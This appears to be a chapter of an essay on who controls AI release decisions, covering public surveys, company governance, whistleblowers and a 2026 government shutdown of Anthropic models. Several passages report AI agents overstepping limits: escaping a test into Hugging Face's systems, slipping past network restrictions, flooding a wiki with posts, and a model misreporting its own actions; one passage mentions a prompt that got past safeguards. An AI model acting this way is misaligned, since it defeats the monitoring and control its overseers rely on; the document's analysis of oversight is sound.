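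The Oversight Board model suits release decisions much less well. Meta can restore a deleted post after a ruling, but a developer can't retrieve an AI model that people have already downloaded. Releasing a model is also more like setting a policy than removing a post, and Meta's Board can only advise on policy. An oversight body for AI would need to make binding decisions about at least the most dangerous releases before they happen. A company could grant that power by contract, but only a law could stop the company from taking it back.

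### When there is no time for a hearing

Developers may object that they can't hold hearings while attackers are exploiting a flaw. Suppose the developer finds a way round the identity check after the release, and each day the flaw stays open adds a 0.1% chance of a deadly attack. Leaving it open during a 30-day consultation would add about 3%, and few hospitals would want the developer to wait that long.

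In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that Chicago's health inspectors could seize and destroy rotten poultry without first giving its owner a hearing, because the food was dangerous and the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. The developer could likewise restrict the model today, publish its reasons within a few days and give the hospitals a hearing within two weeks. The Oversight Board also has a faster procedure for emergencies, which it used for only 2 of its 65 decisions in 2024.

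Urgency is usually a better reason to restrict a model before hearing objections than to release one, because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to undo. If a developer releases a model early because a rival is about to launch, the patients have no reason to accept that competition as grounds for skipping their objections.

AI developers and overseers could also do some of this work before an emergency by agreeing which signs of an attack justify an immediate restriction, who can order it and which hospitals keep their access while it lasts. Hospitals could argue about those terms before any attack, while the developer has time to listen. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach when it lets the maker of an AI medical device agree beforehand on which changes it may make without a new review.

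## Asking the public and deciding what to do with the answers

Appeals and hearings mostly reach people who already have a complaint. To learn what everyone else thinks, some developers have asked members of the public how AI models should behave, or who should make decisions about them. A developer that does this still has to choose whom to ask, how to combine their answers and what to do when it disagrees with them.

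### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write principles for an AI model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, or constitution. Anthropic had already published a constitution for its Claude models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults produced a different one. The sample matched the country on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with anyone.

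Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that training could not put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers gave each statement a score for *group-aware consensus*. If *a* is the share of the first group that agrees with a statement and *b* is the share of the second, then:

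score = *a* × *b*

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's constitution contained. That put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

The formula stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls the process a kind of majority rule, and an example supports that description. Suppose a principle would harm 10% of people, spread evenly across the two groups. If they all object and everyone else agrees, the principle scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and goes into the constitution.

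The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it mostly described good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on what to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They found that both did about equally well on language and maths, but the public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions they tested. It declined more often to give political opinions, but was more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

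The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. Someone who voted for a principle therefore couldn't find out how much difference it had made.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in January 2024 that it would form a team to gather public opinion on its models' behaviour and act on it, as Silicon Republic reported. OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it admitted did not yet reflect broad perspectives, and published a fuller study in August 2025. That study compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its models to behave.

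OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, on subjects where people could reasonably want different answers. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices, but did not read the Spec itself.

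OpenAI then gave the Spec and the same responses to its GPT-5 Thinking model and told it to rank them as the Spec required. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

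The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of responses, as OpenAI's later work did, random rankings would reach 50%. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had learned about people's preferences. OpenAI also chose the requests, so the figure doesn't show what people would think of the rest of the Spec.

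OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher, but not the automated method, noticed that participants would want a model to respond to hints of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks the study had not covered.

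### What OpenAI accepted and what it refused

OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where people wanted something OpenAI already intended but had worded unclearly in the Spec. Its change to the rule on political content was a clarification, because the Spec already allowed general persuasive political writing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study, OpenAI added that writing for a broad audience was acceptable whatever the topic, politician or party. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the new wording, so a user can ask for a speech in support of any candidate. That version also has an example in which the model criticises conversion therapy as unscientific, and an instruction to respond supportively to indirect suicidal remarks. Both match concerns from the study, although the study may not have been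 the only reason for them.

OpenAI turned down two other proposals that had substantial support. One was to allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted. OpenAI refused because someone could use the model to target huge numbers of voters individually. The Spec applies this rule even to a man who mentions his age and his two daughters and asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments for the other side but may not tailor them to him, because anybody could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI also prohibits campaigns from using its models to produce individualised messages, even if a person reviews each one before sending it.

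This refusal seems reasonable to me. A participant who sees one tailored letter can judge whether it is useful or offensive, but not what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them. OpenAI made a similar point about its own study, which recorded people's preferences on single requests and left out wider social effects. But the danger of mass persuasion is a factual question, so OpenAI should show its evidence and reconsider the rule if the evidence changes.

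The second proposal was to let consenting adults have erotica. A large share of participants supported it. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed to do more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that people may not fully consider safety during a brief ranking exercise. OpenAI conceded this too, giving the example of people judging erotica without thinking about children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

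Less than two months later, Sam Altman announced that adults would get erotica after all, and he defended the plan when people objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, after two delays and then pushback from staff, investors and advisors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*). Its stated reason was that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority, 2026, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*).

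The participants' answers didn't change during those seven months, so they can't explain why OpenAI changed course twice. Staff, advisers and investors could respond to an actual launch plan and keep objecting until the company answered them, while the survey participants had given their opinions once and had no further part in the decision. The objectors may well have been right, since they could consider dangers that the ranking exercise left out. But the episode shows how little influence a survey result can have compared with people who are still involved in the decision.

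### Less influence over the highest rules

OpenAI also limits public influence by design. The October Spec gives each rule or instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can vary them. Instructions from business customers rank third, and those from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can set them aside when the context suggests it, for example by swearing a little when a user asks it to talk like a pirate. OpenAI said public input would be valuable at every level, but that it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules. The ban on tailored political persuasion is a root rule, and the restriction on erotica is a system rule.

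There is a good argument for this, since many of the highest rules exist to prevent severe harm. OpenAI should not start helping people make biological weapons just because a survey favoured it. A thousand people's reactions to a few requests are also weak grounds for a rule that will apply to hundreds of millions of users.

However, the public then has the least influence over the rules that people can't change for themselves. Users can ask the model for a different tone, but they have to persuade OpenAI to change a root rule. The level of a rule is also a poor guide to how much public opinion should count. OpenAI's expertise helps it judge whether laboratory instructions would help a terrorist, but not whether adults should be allowed to read erotica, except where it has evidence about the effects. It would do better to give public opinion more weight when the reason for a rule is mainly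 a value judgement.

### Going back to the participants

OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the people whose answers it used. It had to infer general rules from their reactions to particular responses, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a participant who ranks a blunt criticism of astrology first may want the model to criticise all pseudoscience, or may just have preferred the shortest answer.

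OpenAI did contact many of the same people again. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. OpenAI asked them to rank new responses, but not whether the changes to the Spec reflected what they had meant. It could have asked some of the returning participants that as well.

The follow-up tested a better way of learning the reasons behind people's rankings. In the original study, participants had also rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could write their own. The researchers collected about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 requests, and made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. They then used the criteria to score new responses. When two responses had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over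 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, for about 75% of pairs. A developer can therefore predict the crowd's combined ranking fairly well and still misjudge what many individuals want.

The shorter version also leaves out disagreements. One parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the shorter version's criteria for this request, the model should stay neutral but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with that, but a religious parent might not call it neutral. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and that a higher score is not always better. They also published the full set, including the conflicting criteria, so outsiders can see what was left out.

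### What 52,000 Americans said about who should decide

Anthropic's largest survey of the general public, the Anthropic Public Record, covered broader questions, including whom people trust to make decisions about AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

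| Institution | Share who trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The 15% figure suggests that AI companies have little legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense, which depends on what people believe about those in power. The other 85% may not all actively distrust the companies, because Anthropic's percentages generally include people who skipped a question or answered "don't know".

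Only 20% of the public trusted the federal government to make these decisions, but 71% thought government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. These views can be consistent, because someone can want a regulator to check a company without trusting the regulator to run everything. Other answers fit this interpretation. Asked to choose the three best ways to ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% of people included making companies legally liable for harm, 44% included putting safety before growth, and 29% included independent watchdogs with real power. Even among people who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% thought government should be involved.

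People trust AI companies less than they trust the government, so distrust of government is a poor reason for a developer to keep the final say. But these trust figures don't show that companies make bad decisions or that experts, whom people trust more, make good ones.

Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the national results, compared with about 3 points for a simple random sample of 1,000. The larger sample also allows comparisons between states, though the margin is still 9.1 points in Wyoming. A larger sample can't correct for how Anthropic worded the questions or for later events. YouGov finished the fieldwork almost four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, and people may have changed their minds since. Anthropic says it will treat the results as a baseline and repeat the survey regularly.

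### What the answers can justify

In the hospital example, the developer could ask patients how much extra risk they would accept so that small hospitals could test their networks more easily. Patients are the best people to answer that, but they can't tell the developer whether the chance of a deadly attack is 1% or 20%. Most would have read the same few news stories and none would have tested the model, so averaging their guesses would add little. Asking 52,000 people instead of 1,000 would give the developer a more precise measure of what the public believes about the risk, but no better estimate of the risk itself.

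Even on questions of value, a representative sample can hide the views of the people with the most at stake. Suppose 2% of the population depends on small hospitals that would fail the identity check. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and if all 20 objected while everyone else approved, the developer could report 98% support. The developer should survey these patients separately and publish their answers next to the overall result.

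Answering a survey is not consent either. A patient who consents to an operation knows what the surgeon plans to do and can refuse. OpenAI's participants did not know which rules would come out of their rankings and could not block any of them. They also could not consent for everyone else, who had not chosen them as representatives. Because OpenAI picked the requests, participants could prefer one response about an election to another, but they could not decide that someone other than OpenAI should make the rules. Participants in Anthropic's earlier experiment had more control because they could write their own statements, but the researchers supplied the first 21, removed statements they considered unsuitable and chose the scoring formula.

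OpenAI does not claim that its study amounted to consent. It said that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and that a process with so many automated steps might not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the wider approach, arguing that publishing the Spec lets people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is deliberate or a mistake, and requires the company to make any change of rules explicit. OpenAI also says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text.

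These are real benefits. OpenAI also released the data from its 2025 study, so other researchers can check whether it interpreted the answers fairly. And it has a good reason not to let a survey bind it, since the participants would not have to answer for any harm caused by a rule they favoured. But approval by a wide range of employees is still approval by the company whose rules people are questioning.

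Anthropic replies that the companies building AI should not be the only ones to set its direction, and it points beyond surveys to its own proposals for compulsory independent safety tests and a government power to block or recall dangerous systems. If governments adopted these, some decisions would pass to officials whom voters can hold responsible. Until then, Anthropic also decides for itself what to do with the results of its survey.

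A developer could make its surveys harder to ignore by announcing in advance which results would lead it to change a rule. It could then show participants the final wording and publish its reasons for rejecting any popular proposal. OpenAI gave reasons for its two refusals, which meets part of the standard Daniels and Sabin set for a fair process. But it offered no appeal outside the company to participants who found those reasons unconvincing.

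## Advisers, boards and staff who disagree inside the company

Employees, appointed advisers and directors are better placed to object than people who answer a survey, because they usually hear about a release while there is still time to change it, and they can see test results that the public can't. In the hospital example, suppose one of the developer's testers agrees with the outside evaluator that the chance of a deadly attack is 20%, while the rest of the safety team still says 1%. The developer's internal rules determine who hears the tester's objection and whether any of them can stop the release.

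### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Staff test a new model and report on its abilities and, if those are dangerous enough, on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel chosen by OpenAI's leaders, reads the reports and can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

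| Step | Who takes it | Force of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Testing staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Advisory |
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Advisory |
| Decide | Chief executive or a delegate | Binding unless the board reverses it |
| Overrule | Board | Binding |
| Hear about it | Employees who ask for a summary, and the public at major releases | Advisory |

The framework specifies that the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the leadership may decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. If four of five members thought the hospital release was too dangerous, the chair could still recommend it. Members who object often may wonder whether the leadership will reappoint them.

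OpenAI promises to record the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary unless the information is too sensitive, so the tester could find out what the group recommended. The board has less power in practice than on paper, because it can reverse only the decisions it knows to be controversial. Its committee can demand reports, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to send it every decision that goes against the group's advice. OpenAI could easily add that requirement, which would be most useful when the chief executive is under pressure to launch.

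Outside experts have even less power. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, it may consult them but does not have to. The framework leaves the rules for deciding on releases to the older document, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even who does the first step is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

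### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. They had to send their decision and any internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need permission from either. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework instead had internal councils review and approve the plan for any model that came close to a dangerous level of ability, so a council could refuse, at least on paper, even though it was part of the company.

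Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Otherwise the Trust advises the directors and executives, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee.

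Suppose Anthropic has seven directors, four of them chosen by the Trust, and the trustees conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. They can tell the chief executive, who may disagree. They can then ask their four directors to outvote the other three, and if those directors refuse, the Trust can replace them. The new directors could stop the release if it hasn't already happened. Because the Trust can choose directors but can only advise on a particular model, it is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to preventing a single bad decision.

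The seven co-founders also keep a great deal of power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that they jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and each has one vote on how to use it. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and corporate governance committee. Stock exchange rules normally require that committee to be independent, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board.

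*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust. Anthropic's later S-1 filing reduces this worry about outside investors, but Mowshowitz concludes from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders could still overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them. That is a serious weakness, because a dispute over a dangerous release could well set the founders against the trustees. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

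According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share. The Trust will then be much stronger. But Anthropic expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, so the most important decisions may come while the founders are still in control.

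### A safety case with a false assumption

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its research in 2026, after its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" look at these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

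A good safety case states its assumptions, so that people know when the case no longer holds. OpenAI had assumed that models in training could not reach the live internet, and that its monitoring would catch any that did. On 20 September, an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's restrictions and sent questions to another company's chatbot. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours.

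The monitoring had worked, but the staff didn't know what to do about the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting that the run should have stopped automatically, and that its failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A tester who suspects something is wrong needs to know beforehand whether they are allowed to stop the work. Stopping a training run by mistake usually wastes some time and money, so the rule should be to stop the run before arguing about whether it was necessary.

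OpenAI has since moved closer to that rule. In November it announced Control Room, a central system that can halt any research job. Each job needs an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that an order to stop takes effect within 35 seconds, and that jobs involving AI agents need an approved safety case. The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, so the system would have done little to shorten September's delay if people had still spent two hours wondering whether to give it. More importantly, OpenAI's monitoring can now give the order itself when it detects a model on the internet.

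After the incident, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying its safety case had relied on an assumption that proved false. The pause lasted until 1 October while OpenAI investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which OpenAI had committed to pausing under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update it before any model became that dangerous, but it was still working on the update when it announced the pause.

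In both cases a written condition made it easier to argue for stopping, because an employee could point to a false assumption or a threshold without having to persuade the chief executive that safety was worth the delay. But a company can also remove a condition it wrote. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, and dropped the promise in February 2026. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic was arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true, but Anthropic still judges for itself when its safeguards have stopped working.

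OpenAI doesn't claim that its safety cases are as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a post in which the company calls them an "aspirational north star". An approved safety case is therefore limited evidence that a model is safe, but finding that the case doesn't hold is still a good reason to stop.

Concerns from OpenAI's own researchers helped stop a release in the autumn. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after they raised safety concerns during testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. The decision is encouraging, but this was a fairly easy case. Customers don't want an assistant that misleads them,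 and Altman described it as a normal decision to hold back a product that would not have been good for users. OpenAI had also released the previous Astra less than a month earlier. Internal critics have a harder task when customers want the product they object to.

### Adult mode

Many customers wanted erotica from ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to offer it through a feature called adult mode. The company's main argument was that it should treat adults as adults. Bookshops sell erotic novels without asking whether they are good for the reader, so a chatbot company needs a reason to be stricter. This argument is strong as long as any harm falls on an adult who understands what they are choosing, but weaker if children can get access or if users become attached to a chatbot in ways they did not expect.

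In January 2026, all eight members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI reportedly opposed the plan. OpenAI's age checks had also at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given those minors access.

OpenAI could make its age checks stricter, but only by turning away more adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and 12 of them get through. If a stricter setting let only three through but wrongly blocked 10% of adults, OpenAI would keep out nine more minors and inconvenience 90 adults. Many people would accept that trade-off, especially if the adults could prove their age another way. But an engineer can only measure the two error rates, and someone else has to decide how many adults it is acceptable to block to protect one child.

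The council's unanimity is strong evidence only if its members reached their views independently. Their expertise is also more relevant to how sexual conversations with a chatbot affect people than to how much risk adults may choose to take. But OpenAI appointed them to advise it on well-being, so their unanimous objection warranted at least a detailed answer.

The advice alone was evidently not enough to change the decision, since OpenAI only delayed the plan at first and did not shelve it until March. The faulty age checks were a good reason for a delay, but they don't fully explain an indefinite one, because OpenAI could have launched once the checks improved. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects on users first, which is much closer to what a well-being council advises on than to a problem with age checks, so the advice may have had some influence.

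Commercial reasons probably mattered too, because investors had also objected, and OpenAI depended on their money more than it depended on the council. The experts' advice most likely became effective when people with more power agreed with it. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure, since companies rarely publish how much each reason counted when they change their minds.

OpenAI could give the council more influence without giving it a veto. If a majority of members opposed a product, the company could be required to publish a reply before launching it, much as Meta must respond to its Oversight Board. OpenAI could still disagree with its experts, but it would have to do so publicly, while people could still object. OpenAI shelved the feature without ruling it out, so it could also commit to consulting the council again before reviving it.

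### Employees who raise concerns

An employee who loses an argument about safety can take it further inside the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lets staff go to a manager or to the legal, compliance or personnel departments, or report anonymously through a hotline. It prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI, which advises AI workers on whether to report problems, suggests that they first consider how independent the people who handle reports are from management, how the company has treated others who spoke up, and whether senior managers are likely to know about the problem already. If managers know about the problem and have decided to accept it, they may learn nothing from an internal report except who objects.

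California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report those risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines "catastrophic" as roughly more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt in one incident, or over $1 billion in damage. A tester who fears that an attack on a small hospital will kill ten patients might not meet that threshold, and would then have to rely on more general employment law. The act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to.

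That last gap matters because of a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers replied in an open letter to the board and several of the company's advisory bodies. They said they had acted within their responsibilities and that the dismissals would frighten their remaining colleagues. They also urged OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

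OpenAI responded that it had not fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns. In its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not explain it. OpenAI also agreed with the researchers that models' reasoning should stay open to monitoring.

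Either side could be right about the reason for the dismissals. A developer needs to protect some secrets, and a safety researcher who leaks instructions for a cyberattack can cause harm. But colleagues who can't see the evidence may become more cautious even if OpenAI acted fairly. The problem is worse when the rules are hard to apply. A newer version of OpenAI's policy tells staff to report both breaches of AI safety rules and unauthorised disclosures to outsiders. A researcher who warns an evaluator might think they are exposing a safety breach, while the company accuses them of an unauthorised disclosure. An independent investigator could read the evidence in confidence and publish a finding, which would reassure the remaining staff more than a statement from the company that dismissed their colleagues.

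OpenAI has since officially given outsiders some of this access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its unreleased models and internal systems. If those evaluators are allowed to take questions directly from staff, employees will have an authorised way to seek a second opinion.

Employees and managers can also disagree about what to tell the public. In September, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost unused for years. Under the policy OpenAI then adopted, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people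 disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives the group the final say on disclosing incidents, although it can only advise on model releases.

### What a resignation can achieve

Two researchers resigned in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, left soon afterwards. His essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, described in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next. Robinson wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a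 disaster. He thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That is compatible with Robinson's complaint, because a company can keep improving its safeguards and still fall behind if the danger from its models grows faster. A month before Coxon left, Anthropic said publicly that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed.

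The two resignations are evidence of different things. Coxon had worked at both companies and could compare them, but whether one accepts the accusation that they are gambling with lives depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI will become, and many well-informed people disagree about that. Robinson saw the rushed launches directly, and other people can check Robinson's account against the company's records. California's attorney general later made a similar allegation in a lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed before safety. A court may be able to obtain the documents that would show whether Robinson was right.

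People who resign give up pay and influence, so their warnings are more credible than anonymous complaints. They can also speak more freely, although they must usually still keep the company's secrets. But it is hard to trace any particular decision to either departure. OpenAI had already paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before Robinson's essay appeared. It was also under political pressure to admit outside evaluators, which it had promised in an agreement with the White House.

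Resignations also make the company less likely to hear criticism in future. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and that they would have been its most effective critics. Suppose 30 employees review the hospital release and ten think it is too dangerous. If five of the ten resign, the share of reviewers who object falls from a third to a fifth, though nobody has changed their mind. The chief executive may mistake this for growing support for the release.

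Someone deciding whether to resign should consider what they could still change by staying. A tester who can show the board the 20% estimate may do more good inside the company than outside it. If managers have stopped passing on objections, the tester loses much less influence by leaving. Developers can give safety employees more reason to stay by letting any of them send a written objection to the board's safety committee and requiring the committee to answer before the launch.

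## Obeying a government order the developer thinks is wrong

A developer that thinks a government order is wrong can't easily leave the country the way an employee can resign from a company, so it must obey or break the law. If it obeys, it can still try to get the order changed by publishing its reasons for disagreeing and asking for a review. This is called *compliance under protest*.

American labour arbitrators have a similar rule, "obey now, grieve later", under which workers should follow an instruction that may breach their contract and complain afterwards. Harry Shulman, who settled disputes between Ford and its union, explained in 1944 that production could not wait for every argument about an order to go through the complaints procedure. Arbitrators make exceptions for instructions that are illegal or unusually dangerous, since a later ruling can't undo an injury.

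In the hospital example, the developer should usually obey an order to hold the model back, even if it is sure the regulator has misread the evidence. The arbitrators' exceptions come closer to covering an order to release a model that the developer thinks could shut down hospitals. The rule also assumes there is an arbitrator. If nobody independent can review an order, the developer's protest may achieve very little.

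### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, two months after restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that other developers' models were also a concern.

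The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Just after 5 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national used either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

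Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

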